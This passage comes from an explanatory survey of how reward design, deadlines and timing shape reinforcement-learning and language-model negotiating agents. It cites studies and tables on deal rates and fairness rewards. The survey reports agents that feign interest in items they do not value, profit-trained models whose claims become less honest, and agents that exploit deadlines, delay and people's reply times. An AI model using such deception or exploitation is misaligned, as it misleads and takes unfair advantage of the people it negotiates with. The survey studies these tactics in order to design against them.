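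The remedy also has to match the negotiation the agent will face. If the builder randomises the turn limit only in training and the real negotiation has a known last turn, a person who understands the deadline can hold out against an agent that never learned about one. Randomising the number of turns also doesn't help with deadlines measured in clock time.

### When talk costs nothing

Cao and colleagues also varied whether agents' statements were binding. A proposal committed the agent that made it, but a free message was a string of symbols with no fixed meaning and no consequences. Self-interested agents that had only free messages mostly repeated a single symbol and learned nothing from each other. Agents that shared a reward used free messages to reach 99% of the maximum joint welfare.

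A self-interested agent can do more with messages that don't directly affect its score when its listener already understands them and expects them to be honest. Lewis and colleagues, at Facebook AI Research and Georgia Tech, created this situation by training agents on human conversation. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk 15 cents per negotiation, plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximum score. The workers typed whatever they liked. Once one of them marked the talk as finished, each separately entered the deal they thought they had made. Only these entries affected the score, and if they conflicted, both workers scored zero.

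The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate these conversations. It wrote fluent English but compromised too readily. They then had one copy of it negotiate with another and rewarded the first for its own points. After each conversation, every word the agent had produced received credit of

γ^(T−t) × (r − μ),

where r is the agent's score, μ is its running average score, T is the length of the conversation, t is the word's position and γ is 0.95. Words from better-than-average negotiations became more likely, and words near the end received the most credit. The formula has no term for honesty, patience or the other side's points.

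Before each message, some agents also generated ten candidates, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the candidate with the highest expected score. The table gives average scores out of 10, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

| Agent | Agent / imitation model | Deals | Agent / person | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 / 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 / 5.8 | 76.5% |
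| Reward training | 7.1 / 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 / 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation and look-ahead | 7.3 / 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 / 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reward training and look-ahead | 8.3 / 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 / 4.2 | 57.2% |

Counting failed negotiations, reward training lowered the agent's average score against people from 4.7 points to 4.3. Look-ahead without reward training was the only change that improved on imitation. Lewis and colleagues' conclusion that reward-trained agents outperform imitators in negotiations with people holds only for the deals they closed, which were worth 6.4 points to the reward-trained agent and 6.2 to the imitator.

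Hard bargaining can be wasteful. When dealing with people, the agent with both reward training and look-ahead earned about the same as the imitator, 4.6 points against 4.7, but the people earned 1.6 points less than they did with the imitator. This is probably because the goal-driven agents persisted, tending to rephrase the same demand each turn, which worked better on the imitation model than on people. People often chose to leave without a deal rather than give in, even though that earned them zero points.

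Lewis and colleagues also found "numerous cases" of feigned interest, though they do not say how common it was. In one negotiation, the agent valued two hats at 5 points each and everything else at nothing. It first asked for the hats and four books, then gave up the books as a concession. The agent got all 10 of its points and the person got 6. Refusing to compromise mostly lost deals, but feigning interest worked here because the person believed the agent was giving something up.

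The agent also had a habit of opening a message with words such as "I agree" and then making a counter-offer. The people it negotiated with found this frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned from the human data that those words usually come just before a deal.

### The "secret language"

In mid-2017, news reports claimed that Facebook had shut down chatbots because they had invented a secret language. Lewis and colleagues had already described the underlying problem in a paper that June. When they updated both agents together during training, the conversations drifted away from human language. The reward depended only on the score, so training did not favour English over anything else that scored as well.

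The researchers dealt with this in two ways. They kept the training partner fixed, so the agent always negotiated with something that wrote like a person. After every four updates from reward, they made one from the human conversations, which pulled the agent back towards ordinary English. These were choices about how to train an agent for use with people, and nothing in the paper suggests that the programs were concealing anything.

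The reward-trained agent still drifted somewhat from human language. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts human messages, was 5.86, compared with 5.47 for the imitator. Lewis and colleagues caution that this may partly reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English. The agents could negotiate with people, few of whom appeared to realise they were talking to a machine.

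### Separating strategy from wording

Interleaving human data is meant to correct bad language during training. He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, tried to prevent it by not using the reward to train the wording. In their agent, a parser turns each message into a short code, such as "propose, price 150". A manager chooses the code for the reply, and a generator then finds a suitable human-written sentence and fills in the price. Reinforcement learning changes only the manager, which chooses from fewer than ten kinds of move.

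They tested this on Deal or No Deal and on a new task, bargaining over real items from the classified-advertising site Craigslist. In the Craigslist task, an agent scored 1 for getting its target price, 0 for the midpoint between the two sides' targets, and −1 if there was no deal. Mechanical Turk workers bargained with each agent and rated from 1 to 5 how reasonable and human its behaviour was.

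The average reward in the last column is calculated from the published figures, treating the published scores as averages over completed deals.

| Negotiator on Craigslist | Human-likeness | Deals | Score in deals | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.3 | 91% | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Imitates words | 3.0 | 75% | −0.32 | −0.49 |
| Imitates moves | 3.3 | 84% | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| Imitates moves, with hand-written price rules | 3.6 | 75% | 0.23 | −0.08 |
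| Rewarded for price, chooses words | 1.7 | 31% | 1.00 | −0.38 |
| Rewarded for price, chooses moves | 2.8 | 22% | 1.00 | −0.56 |

Training on words produced an agent whose three most common sentences made up 81.6% of everything it wrote. Training on moves produced more natural conversations, but the agent still insisted on its price and closed even fewer deals. Its average reward, which it was trained to maximise, is the lowest in the table.

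The penalty for failure did not prevent this, because failure was rare in training. The simulated partner often agreed after a few turns of insistence, while people became annoyed. The demand was also as extreme as the scoring allowed. When one side gets its full target price, the other scores −1, the same as for no deal, so a counterpart with the same scoring would have gained nothing by accepting.

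The agent with hand-written rules did better. It split the difference when making a counter-offer and refused anything below its bottom line. He et al. could add these rules easily because price was a separate part of each move. Separating strategy from wording made the strategy easier to see and change, but did not by itself make it acceptable to people.

He et al. also rewarded some agents for keeping conversations going. The version that chose moves asked more questions and delayed submitting an offer, sometimes even after the two sides had agreed, because the protocol had no penalty for delay.

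### Training language models on profit

Language models already write fluently, so the remaining question is how pursuing profit changes what they say. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studies models that buy and sell groceries such as rice and bananas. The buyer has a highest price it should pay, and the seller has a lowest price it should accept. The gap between these limits is the surplus to divide.

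In each round, both sides send a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. If they have not traded after a fixed number of rounds, both get nothing. Neither side can make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer, but messages are not binding and the reward includes no penalty for lying.

The researchers first tested five models without extra training: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5.2 rated their honesty from 0 (outright lies about the limit) to 4 (fully helpful), with 2 for withholding information without misleading anyone. When one side knew both limits, it averaged between 1.01 and 1.26. Its misleading claims did not help, and the side with less information got the larger share of the surplus. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest the informed side gave way to the other's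 ambitious opening price.

They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to earn as large a share of the surplus as possible. They trained it separately as a buyer and as a seller, against an untrained copy, using two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and CISPO. The table compares trained and untrained models on the same scenarios, when the trained side knows both limits. Prices and earnings are fractions of the surplus.

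| Trained side | Algorithm | Change in price | Change in own earnings | Change in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

All four trained models got better prices and received lower honesty ratings. The CISPO seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit. The buyer's average earnings fell from 0.63 of the surplus to slightly below zero, so the buyer would have done better to walk away. The seller's deal rate also fell by 28 percentage points, which helps explain why its earnings rose much less than its price.

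The protocol allowed a buyer to agree to a price above its own limit. A firm could protect its buyer with a few lines of code that reject such prices, like the bottom-line rule that He and colleagues added. This would cap the buyer's loss, though the seller could still lie.

Training one model to play both sides produced deals that favoured the seller, and more negotiations failed. In one condition, joint welfare fell from 0.90 to 0.83 of the surplus.

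The evidence on price is stronger than the evidence on honesty. GPT-5.2 could see the offers and both limits when it rated honesty, so a high asking price may have lowered the score. In one published example, a seller's opening message was equally bland before and after training, but the asking price rose from $5.50 to $7.00 and the seller's honesty rating for the whole negotiation fell from 2 to 0. With CISPO, an untrained seller's rating also fell when it faced a trained buyer, although the seller itself had not changed. The GRPO results show less of this problem, since the untrained side's ratings changed little.

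The size of the effect also depends on one training step, in which the researchers converted each reward into a rank among 16 attempts at the same scenario. Without this step, the CISPO buyer's loss of honesty halved to 0.18, while the GRPO buyer's was still 0.30. Both losses remained statistically significant.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained only one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, and every negotiation was a single encounter between programs. An untrained language model that keeps trading at a loss is a much easier counterpart than the people who walked away from Lewis and colleagues' agents. The price gains might shrink or disappear against human counterparts, especially if they could remember a seller that misled them.

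## Checking what the clock invites

Counting turns doesn't measure how long a turn takes or what someone loses by waiting. An agent can use time against a counterpart by waiting for a deadline, by refusing until the other side gives in, or by acting faster than a person can read and answer. A builder should check for each tactic separately, because they depend on different parts of the setup.

### Waiting for a deadline

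Backward induction needs a last turn that both sides know about. In many negotiations, each side has its own deadline and keeps it secret. A seller may need cash by Friday, for example, without the buyer knowing.

Sandholm and Vulkan (1999), in *Bargaining with Deadlines*, analysed programs that divide a fixed surplus under private deadlines and can make or accept offers at any moment. They proved that in the only equilibrium outcome for rational agents, both wait until the earlier deadline, when the agent whose time has run out concedes everything.

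This happens because an early offer suggests that the agent making it is short of time. Suppose two agents have ten points to divide and one offers 4 to the other. An agent with a late deadline could expect to get all ten by waiting, so the offer probably comes from an agent with an early deadline. The other agent should refuse and wait for more. If it accepts, its own time must be short, and the proposer would have done better to outwait it. The same reasoning applies to an offer of 5 or 6, so rational agents never agree to share the points. In most cases, the result is the same even if agents lose value by waiting.

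Average scores can hide such an outcome. If each agent is equally likely to have the later deadline, both average 5 points, and the Nash product of those averages is 25, the same as for an even split. But every deal is 10–0 and has a Nash product of zero. Anyone judging an agent should therefore look at individual deals as well as averages.

A longer deadline can be an advantage even when it isn't secret. In *Dynamic Matching and Bargaining*, Hurkens and Vulkan (2006) modelled a market in which paired traders know each other's deadlines and can return to meet someone else if they fail to agree. Traders with longer deadlines did better. Software that can bargain all week has this advantage over a person who wants to finish by the evening, even if it has learned nothing about deadlines.

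### People wait too

People often settle at the last minute too, so a late deal does not by itself show that a bargainer is a machine. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites a sample of civil court cases in which 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13% on the day itself. It also summarises experiments that Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker published in 1988, in which agreements bunched near the end of the allotted time. Changes in the bargaining conditions affected this pattern less than they affected other features of the outcome.

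Gneezy and colleagues then ran their own experiment to test whether people delay on purpose. A proposer offered a responder part of 25 tokens, worth 5 cents each. After a rejection, the proposer had to make a higher offer or end the game with nothing for either side. Backward induction predicts that the responder will get almost everything if there is no deadline, because the responder can keep refusing while the proposer still has something to gain from another offer. The prediction reverses when there is a deadline, because the proposer can wait until the last second and make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

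In the experiment, 96 participants, mostly students, each played 25 games with changing partners. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published averages, with failed games counted as zero.

| Deadline | Responder's tokens in agreed deals | Games with a deal | Proposer's tokens per game | Responder's tokens per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.34 | 87% | 10.2 | 11.7 |
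| Three minutes | 11.48 | 80% | 10.8 | 9.2 |
| One minute | 10.52 | 78% | 11.3 | 8.2 |

Proposers did delay. With a one-minute deadline, 87.5% of agreements came in the last 10 seconds. With three minutes, 75.6% came in the last 20 seconds, so proposers were not simply short of time. Responders usually accepted within a few seconds of the final proposal, which suggests the proposers caused the delay.

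Waiting moved the split in the proposer's favour, but much less than backward induction predicts. With a one-minute deadline, proposers earned 1.1 more tokens per game than with no deadline, and responders earned 3.4 fewer. About two-thirds of the responders' loss did not go to proposers, because more games ended without a deal.

Builders can compare an agent's offers with these figures. Human proposers who waited until the last few seconds still left the responder about 42% of the tokens. An agent that makes a similar offer at the last moment is doing what people do, but if it offers only a tenth, it is taking far more than they did.

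The comparison has to come from a similar situation, though, because people also bargain harder when they have alternatives and practice. When proposers had a second responder to turn to and a three-minute deadline, the average accepted offer fell to 8.45 tokens. By the last five games it was 7.07, or 28% of the total.

### What waiting is worth

The cost of delay is often a setting that the designer controls. Suppose a counterpart concedes one more point each round for ten rounds, so that an agent can get *t* points by settling in round *t*. If every round multiplies the value of a deal by a discount *d*, settling in round *t* is worth

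t × dᵗ.

| Settle in round | No cost of delay | Discount 0.95 | Discount 0.9 | Discount 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.57 | 2.19 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.26 | 2.62 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.87 | 2.95 | 1.64 |
| 7 | 7 | 4.89 | 3.35 | 1.47 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.67 | 3.49 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.99 | 3.49 | 1.07 |

With a discount *d* of 0.95, the agent still does best by waiting until round 10, which is worth 5.99. At 0.8, rounds 4 and 5 are best, at 1.64 each. Waiting one more round after round *t* is better for the agent whenever *d* is greater than *t*/(*t* + 1). To make the agent settle in round 1, the designer would have to set the discount below one-half, which removes more than half of a deal's value every round.

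Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives a more general formula for a counterpart that concedes by the clock. If *c* describes how early it concedes, the best time to settle is

t* = −1 / (c × ln d),

or the deadline, if that comes first. Steady concessions have *c* = 1, and larger values mean that most concessions come early. With *c* = 1, the formula gives 4.5 rounds at a discount of 0.8 and 19.5 rounds at 0.95, which agrees with the table. The total length of the negotiation does not appear in it, so postponing the deadline makes no difference to an agent that already settles before then.

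### Training agents to wait

Chang tested whether agents would learn this timing by themselves. The agents negotiated over three issues for up to 20 rounds against scripted opponents that conceded according to the clock. One neural network decided whether to accept an offer and another made offers. The reward was the value of the deal, or −1 if the agent reached no deal.

Waiting earned the accepting network more, until it began to run into the deadline and lose a point. The offering network learned to make offers the script would reject, prolonging the negotiation until the script had conceded more. With no penalty for delay, negotiations lasted an average of 15.1 rounds against a script that conceded steadily and 16.9 against one that made most of its concessions late. The agent earned more than 80% of the maximum.

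When delay was penalised, agents settled earlier. In one set of tests, their average stopping time was within about 8% of the calculated best time. Chang found that their timing was least accurate where waiting made little difference to the payoff. In the 0.9 column above, for example, every round from 7 to 10 yields a payoff between 3.35 and 3.49, so training barely favours one over another. A designer who sets only a small penalty for delay may therefore get agents whose timing is largely random.

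Delay sometimes helps. Chang also trained two copies together in a game where the amount to share grew by 30% each round. They learned to continue for almost 20 rounds, which left much more to divide.

Chang's scripted opponents kept conceding no matter how the agent behaved, but a person might stop conceding or leave. The experiment therefore shows that an agent will discover this weakness if its training partner has it.

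### Outlasting the other side

A person may also give way after several refusals, well before any deadline. Green and Plunkett trained an agent that learned to use persistence on eBay's Best Offer listings. A seller posts a list price, and each side can then make up to three offers. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) describes data from over 88 million of these listings, more than 25 million of which led to bargaining.

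*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Green and Plunkett, 2023) describes an agent trained on simulated eBay users, because training on eBay itself would have meant listing millions of items or making millions of offers. The simulator is a neural network trained on records of past negotiations. It predicts when buyers arrive, what they offer and how sellers reply, given the listing and the offers so far. The agent practised against millions of simulated people in a couple of days.

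*The Science of the Deal* (2022), which introduced the agent, found that as a buyer it made lower first offers than people and bargained longer. Simple strategies based on its behaviour bought more items, at lower prices, than human buyers did. As a seller, the agent sold more items at higher prices. It rejected most first offers, especially generous ones. A buyer who asks for only a small discount is probably willing to pay more, and buyers often paid the full list price after a rejection.

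Green and Plunkett say they trained the agent to exploit people. Its selling tactic fits the definition of exploitation used here, because it takes more from generous buyers than human sellers usually do. In their 2023 account, they describe the gains only in words, saying the learned strategy "meaningfully outperforms" human play.

The counterparts were all simulated, so the gains are predictions about what eBay users would do, and some of those predictions could be wrong. The data record whether an offer came with a message but not what the message said, and Green and Plunkett note that a nice message and a rude one might get different replies. Rejections may pose a similar problem. If sellers of especially desirable items reject more offers, their buyers may pay full price because they want the item, and the simulation could treat the rejection as the cause. The simulation accounts for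 the listing's features, but these may not capture everything that made the item attractive.

The simulated buyers also behave like people who mostly dealt with other people. If many sellers started using an agent that rejects generous first offers, buyers would have a reason to stop making them.

The eBay results do not show that the agent wins by tiring people out. Each side gets only three offers, so the agent cannot repeat a demand for long, and Green and Plunkett suggest that a rejection works by convincing the buyer that the list price is firm. The clearest evidence about repeated demands is still the experiment by Lewis and colleagues, in which agents kept rephrasing the same demand and people often walked away.

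Repeating an offer can make sense even when nobody gets tired. *What Slips the Mind Stalls the Deal* (2025) models bargaining with someone who cannot track how much time has passed. In one equilibrium, the proposer repeats its preferred offer until the final period and only then considers conceding. The respondent sometimes accepts and sometimes holds out. The respondent's confusion about time gives them bargaining power, because the proposer cannot count on the respondent to give in. Losing track of time therefore does not always make a person easier to exploit, at least when they respond as rationally as the model assumes.

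### Acting faster than a person can

Researchers who built agents for video games ran into the problem of speed early. In 2017, a reinforcement-learning agent for the fighting game Super Smash Bros. beat professional players while reacting several times faster than a person can. Researchers later added a delay to bring its reactions closer to human speed. OpenAI also gave its agents for the team game Dota 2 a reaction delay, but critics objected that the agents read the state of the game directly instead of watching a screen.

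The dispute over StarCraft II was about how to measure speed. In early 2019, DeepMind showed its agent AlphaStar beating two professionals and pointed out that it averaged fewer actions per minute than they did. Critics replied that human averages include many redundant clicks, and that AlphaStar could act in short, precise bursts that no person could match. DeepMind later limited how many actions the agent could take in any five seconds.

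The same distinction applies to bargaining. A limit on an agent's average reply time would still let it make a burst of offers just before a deadline. The proposers in Gneezy and colleagues' experiment had to leave enough time for their offer to go through and for the responder to click. A program with faster reactions could wait much longer before making an offer, leaving a person enough time to accept but not to think or make a counter-offer.

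Software can also learn from how quickly a person replies. *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* reports that eBay buyers and sellers take hours longer to reject good offers than bad ones, and hours longer to accept bad offers than good ones. A slow rejection therefore suggests that the offer was close to acceptable. An agent that records reply times could use them to decide how much more to offer, while replying at a constant speed so that its own timing reveals nothing.

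People can partly protect themselves. According to the University of Birmingham's *Taking time to seal a deal reveals insights into online buyers*, buyers in another set of experiments rejected offers faster when they knew the other side could see their response times, though the times still conveyed useful information. Someone who doesn't know that an agent is timing them has no reason to do this.

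### Language models and real-time deadlines

Chang's agents received the current round as an input, so they could learn what to do as the deadline approached. A language model may have no clock. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested two copies of a model negotiating a job offer with a time limit of four, five or six minutes. Each message used up time as if someone were speaking it at 150 words a minute.

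When the researchers told GPT-5.1-chat-latest the time limit only once, at the start, it closed 4% of deals. When they showed it the remaining time at every turn, it closed 32%. With a limit of five to nine turns instead of a time limit, it closed 98% to 100%.

The model had enough time to reach a deal. When it saw the limit only once, its messages averaged 93 words, or about 37 seconds each. Five such messages take just over three minutes, less than the shortest limit, and the same model almost always reached a deal when it had only five turns. It apparently failed to concede faster as time ran out. The countdown barely changed the offers but made the other copy much more likely to accept them.

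A message at every turn telling GPT-5.1-chat-latest to act with urgency worked better than a countdown, even though the message gave no times. Sehgal and colleagues also asked three models to work out the elapsed and remaining time themselves, with mixed results. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Told the limit once | Shown the time left each turn | Asked to track time itself |
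|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 24% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 35% | 14% |

More reasoning could lead to fewer deals. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B closed about 31% of deals. With reasoning switched on, it produced about 2,500 reasoning tokens (short pieces of text) before each message. Without the countdown, it then ran out of time after very few turns and closed no deals.

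The countdown's benefit was statistically significant for only five of the ten model configurations. Several others closed almost no deals in any condition, so their failures are weak evidence about how they handle time. All the models date from 2025, and later ones may do better. Sehgal and colleagues also had no human comparison group, so nobody knows how many deals people would have closed after hearing the limit only once.

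A high deal rate under a turn limit does not show that people would accept how an agent behaves. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, tested 13 language-model agents in price negotiations with a fixed number of rounds. The strongest models closed nearly every possible deal but differed in how much of the surplus they captured and how well they judged the other side. The counterparts in the test vary in hidden urgency, so a builder could use it to check whether an agent takes more from someone in a hurry.

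These results suggest checking the two kinds of agent for opposite problems. If an agent has a clock and is rewarded for its earnings, its builder should look for deliberate waiting. Builders who use a language model without a clock should first make sure that the model can finish in time. Adding a clock and then training the model for reward could lead it to miss deadlines deliberately instead of by accident.

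### Remedies and what they cost

Reducing a deal's value each round deters an agent from waiting for gradual concessions, but the reduction has to be steep. In the ten-round example, a discount factor of 0.8 brings the settlement forward from round 10 to round 4 or 5, but by round 4 the deal has lost 59% of its value for both sides. A person who needs time to read an offer also loses value, even if the agent caused most of the delay.

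A builder can avoid that by penalizing only the agent, and only for the time it uses. The principal may then give up some earnings, because the agent settles early even when the delay itself would do no harm. The penalty may also fail when both sides have private deadlines, since Sandholm and Vulkan found that the deadline usually outweighs the loss from waiting.

Random endings affect the agent's incentives much as discounting does, but they also leave some people without a settlement. If a negotiation has a 20% chance of ending before each settlement opportunity, waiting until round *t* is worth t × 0.8ᵗ on average, the same as with a discount of 0.8. The agent still waits until round 4 or 5, and by round 4, 59% of negotiations have ended with nothing. With a 5% chance, it waits until round 10, by which point 40% have ended with nothing. Cao and colleagues got agents to settle early by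 randomising the turn limit, but waiting can still be worth the risk if the counterpart reliably concedes a little more each round.

Delaying an agent's responses removes its speed advantage but uses up time. The ten-second wait that Li and colleagues added before each agent move may have caused many of the time-outs in their study with people. Giving each side its own clock would keep the agent's delay from using up the person's time.

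A delay can also change how people bargain. Fong and Waisman (2025), in *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, studied millions of eBay negotiations and found that the longer one side took to reply, the less likely the other was to make a counter-offer. A pause that a builder adds for fairness could therefore discourage a person from continuing. The safest pause is short, the same for every offer, and outside the agent's control, since an agent that can choose its reply times might learn to feign reluctance.

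Last-second offers need a different remedy, because slowing the agent down does not stop it from timing its offers. The protocol could guarantee the person a minimum time to answer, extending the deadline if necessary. This makes the finishing time less certain and can shift bargaining power. When Gneezy and colleagues' game had no deadline, responders got slightly more than half of the tokens in agreed deals. An extension that allows one reply but no further offers would keep the negotiation short, but it would leave the agent with the last offer.

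## Choosing what the agent is rewarded for

Besides using turn limits and delay penalties to change how much an agent gains from a tactic, a builder can change what the agent is rewarded for. Most of the agents described so far were rewarded only for their own points, but a training simulator can usually calculate what a deal is worth to both sides, so the reward can include the other side's payoff. The finished agent doesn't need access to that payoff, because it acts on what it can observe, using what it learned in training.

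### Five rewards and the deals they favour

As before, u₁ and u₂ are the agent's and the other side's payoffs, and d₁ and d₂ are what they get without a deal. Builders have five main options:

1. Own payoff: u₁
2. Joint payoff: u₁ + u₂
3. Nash product: (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)
4. The smaller gain: min(u₁ − d₁, u₂ − d₂)
5. Inequity aversion: u₁ − a × max(0, u₂ − u₁) − b × max(0, u₁ − u₂)

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the last formula in 1999 because pure selfishness did not explain how people behaved in experiments. The weight *a* measures how much someone dislikes being behind, and *b* how much they dislike being ahead. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (Chawla, Wu and colleagues, 2023) turned the formula into a reward for negotiating agents and set both weights to 0.75 for an agent it called fair.

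Suppose only four deals are possible and both sides get zero if they make no deal. The table shows the reward for each deal, with the agent's payoff written first and the highest reward in bold.

| Reward | 9–1 | 8–4 | 5–5 | 3–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | **9** | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Joint payoff | 10 | 12 | 10 | **13** |
| Nash product | 9 | **32** | 25 | 30 |
| Smaller gain | 1 | 4 | **5** | 3 |
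| Inequity aversion, a = b = 0.75 | 3 | **5** | **5** | −2.25 |

Rewarding the agent for the joint payoff favours the deal that is worst for its own principal, who may reasonably object. When the total is fixed, a 5–5 split also earns the same reward as a 10–0 split, so training does not favour the even one.

Unlike the smaller gain, the Nash product can give a less equal deal a higher reward because its total is larger. It is also better suited to cases where the two sides measure their payoffs in different units, such as dollars and days, because doubling one side's scale doubles the product for every deal and leaves the ranking of deals unchanged. The joint payoff, the smaller gain and inequity aversion all compare the two sides' points directly, so a change of scale can change which deal the agent prefers.

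### A fairness weight can work like a switch

When two sides divide ten points and the agent is ahead with x points, inequity aversion gives it a reward of

x − b × (2x − 10).

With a penalty of b for each point of the agent's lead, a 5–5 split is worth 5 and a 7–3 split is worth 7 − 4b, so the agent prefers 7–3 only if b is below 0.5. Each further point it takes changes the reward by 1 − 2b, however large its lead, so no value of b makes 6–4 earn more than every other split. At b = 0.49 the agent earns the most by taking all ten points, and only the other side's refusals limit it, while at b = 0.51 it earns the most from an even split.

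The switching point also moves with the size of the total. An agent choosing between 8–4 and 5–5 switches at b = 0.75, so those deals tie in the table. A builder who tunes the weight on one kind of deal may therefore get different behaviour on another. Penalising the square of the gap would make the switch gradual. With a penalty of one-eighth of the squared gap, 6–4 is worth 5.5 to the agent, while 5–5 and 7–3 are each worth 5.

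The other weight, *a*, affects what the agent refuses. An offer of x points, where x is below 5, is worth x − a × (10 − 2x). At a = 0.75 this is negative if x is less than 3, so the agent would rather have no deal, as many people would. Comp1, in the DeepMind study, had only this half of the formula.

*Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) describes a negotiator with a single weight for its social attitude. With weights of 1 for self-interested and 2 for prosocial, the prosocial version conceded everything. After the weights were rescaled to 0.2 and 0.6, even the prosocial version kept 34.4 points out of an average joint total of 37.0. People classed as prosocial kept 17.9 out of 36.4. Because the two joint totals were close, a builder who looked only at that measure would have missed how little the agent left its partner.

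The behaviour of programs that learn the ultimatum game also depends on this choice. In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (2026), responders earned less than proposers when fairness had a weight of 0.2, while at 0.8 fairness became the main influence on learning. Testing several weights on either side of the intended one takes little effort and shows whether the agent is near a point where its behaviour switches.

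### Making failure expensive

A builder can also leave the other side's payoff out of the reward and penalise failed negotiations. If the person accepts an offer with probability p and the agent would keep k points, a penalty of L for no deal gives an expected reward of

p × k − (1 − p) × L.

At the illustrative acceptance rates from the ultimatum game, with a penalty of L points for a refused offer, the agent earns an average of 5.4 − 0.1L by offering 4 and 4.9 − 0.02L by offering 5. Once the penalty exceeds 6.25 points, an even split earns the agent more, although its reward still doesn't depend on the person's payoff. The penalty works only if the training partner refuses bad offers, which He and colleagues' simulated partner seldom did.

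The penalty must not make a terrible deal score higher than a sensible refusal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made a model less selective than it had been after learning from examples. The reward was zero both for walking away from a bad deal and for accepting one, so the model had no incentive to walk away. The paper suggests an explicit penalty for deals beyond the principal's limit. Such a penalty would also have given Miceli-Barone and colleagues' buyers a reason to refuse prices above their limits.

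### Selfish and prosocial agents in contract talks

In *Prosocial or Selfish?*, Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018) compared rewards by having agents negotiate a contract with six possible clauses. Each side privately valued every clause at a nonzero whole number between −12 and 12. The positive values added up to 12 and the negative ones to −12. An offer listed which clauses to include, and a side accepted by repeating the offer it had just received. The negotiation failed if there was no agreement after 30 offers. The researchers divided scores by 12, so a side's best possible deal was worth 1.

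A neural network chose how many clauses to change in the other side's last offer, and a fixed rule made the changes that most improved the agent's score. Sunder and colleagues kept this rule partly to stop the network from learning habits that would work only with other programs.

The selfish agent's reward was its own score. The prosocial agent also received its own score, but only if the deal was *optimal*, meaning that both sides scored above zero and neither could do better without the other doing worse. Any other deal earned the prosocial agent −0.5. Both agents received −0.5 for failing to agree. The prosocial agent therefore had a reason to avoid waste and to leave the other side something, but no reason to prefer an equal division.

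The researchers trained four agents by pitting selfish and prosocial agents against each other and against their own kind. A fifth agent, META, chose among the other four's offers at each turn and was rewarded for the joint payoff. The researchers' colleagues, 38 in all, were to play three games against each agent.

The last column of the table multiplies the agent's score by its agreement rate, so that negotiations that end without a deal count as zero. This column applies if the published scores are averages over agreed deals only.

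| Agent's reward | Training partner | Deals | Agent's score | Person's score | Agent's score if failures were left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Prosocial | 72% | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 74% | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Prosocial | Prosocial | 87% | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Prosocial | Selfish | 93% | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Joint (META) | All four agents | 88% | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

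Which agent did best depends on whether the scores count failures as zero or leave them out. If failures are left out, both selfish agents earned less per game than every other agent. If they count as zero, the selfish agent trained against a prosocial one earned the most.

The published win rates leave out games that ended without a deal. This agent's 68.5% matches 50 wins in 73 deals, but it played 101 games, so it outscored the person in only about half of them. The scores, however, probably include the games without a deal. Both selfish agents and the prosocial agent trained against its own kind reached optimal deals in 81% to 82% of their agreements. Dividing the two sides' combined scores by the agreement rate gives 1.37 to 1.38 per deal for all three. If the scores left out games without a deal, the prosocial agent's deals would have been worth 1.20 and the selfish agents' only about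 1.0, which is hard to explain when the deals were equally efficient.

On the more likely reading, selfishness raised the agent's score only slightly. The top-scoring selfish agent earned 0.03 more than the prosocial agent trained against agents of its own kind (about 0.4 points on the original 12-point scale), while the people it dealt with earned 0.23 less (2.8 points). Sunder and colleagues report no margins of error, and about 100 games per agent are too few to establish such a small gain.

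The payment scheme may have made people tougher negotiators. The researchers told them to maximise their scores but rewarded them for each game in which they outscored the agent. Someone who was behind had nothing to gain towards that reward by accepting a deal, even a profitable one. The percentages fit about 500 games instead of the planned 570, so the results may omit some negotiations.

### A selfish reward with a stubborn partner

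Sunder and colleagues changed both the training partner and the reward, but Chawla and colleagues separated the effects of these changes more fully. Chawla's team used Lewis and colleagues' version of Deal or No Deal and, like Lewis's team, started from a model that imitated human conversations.

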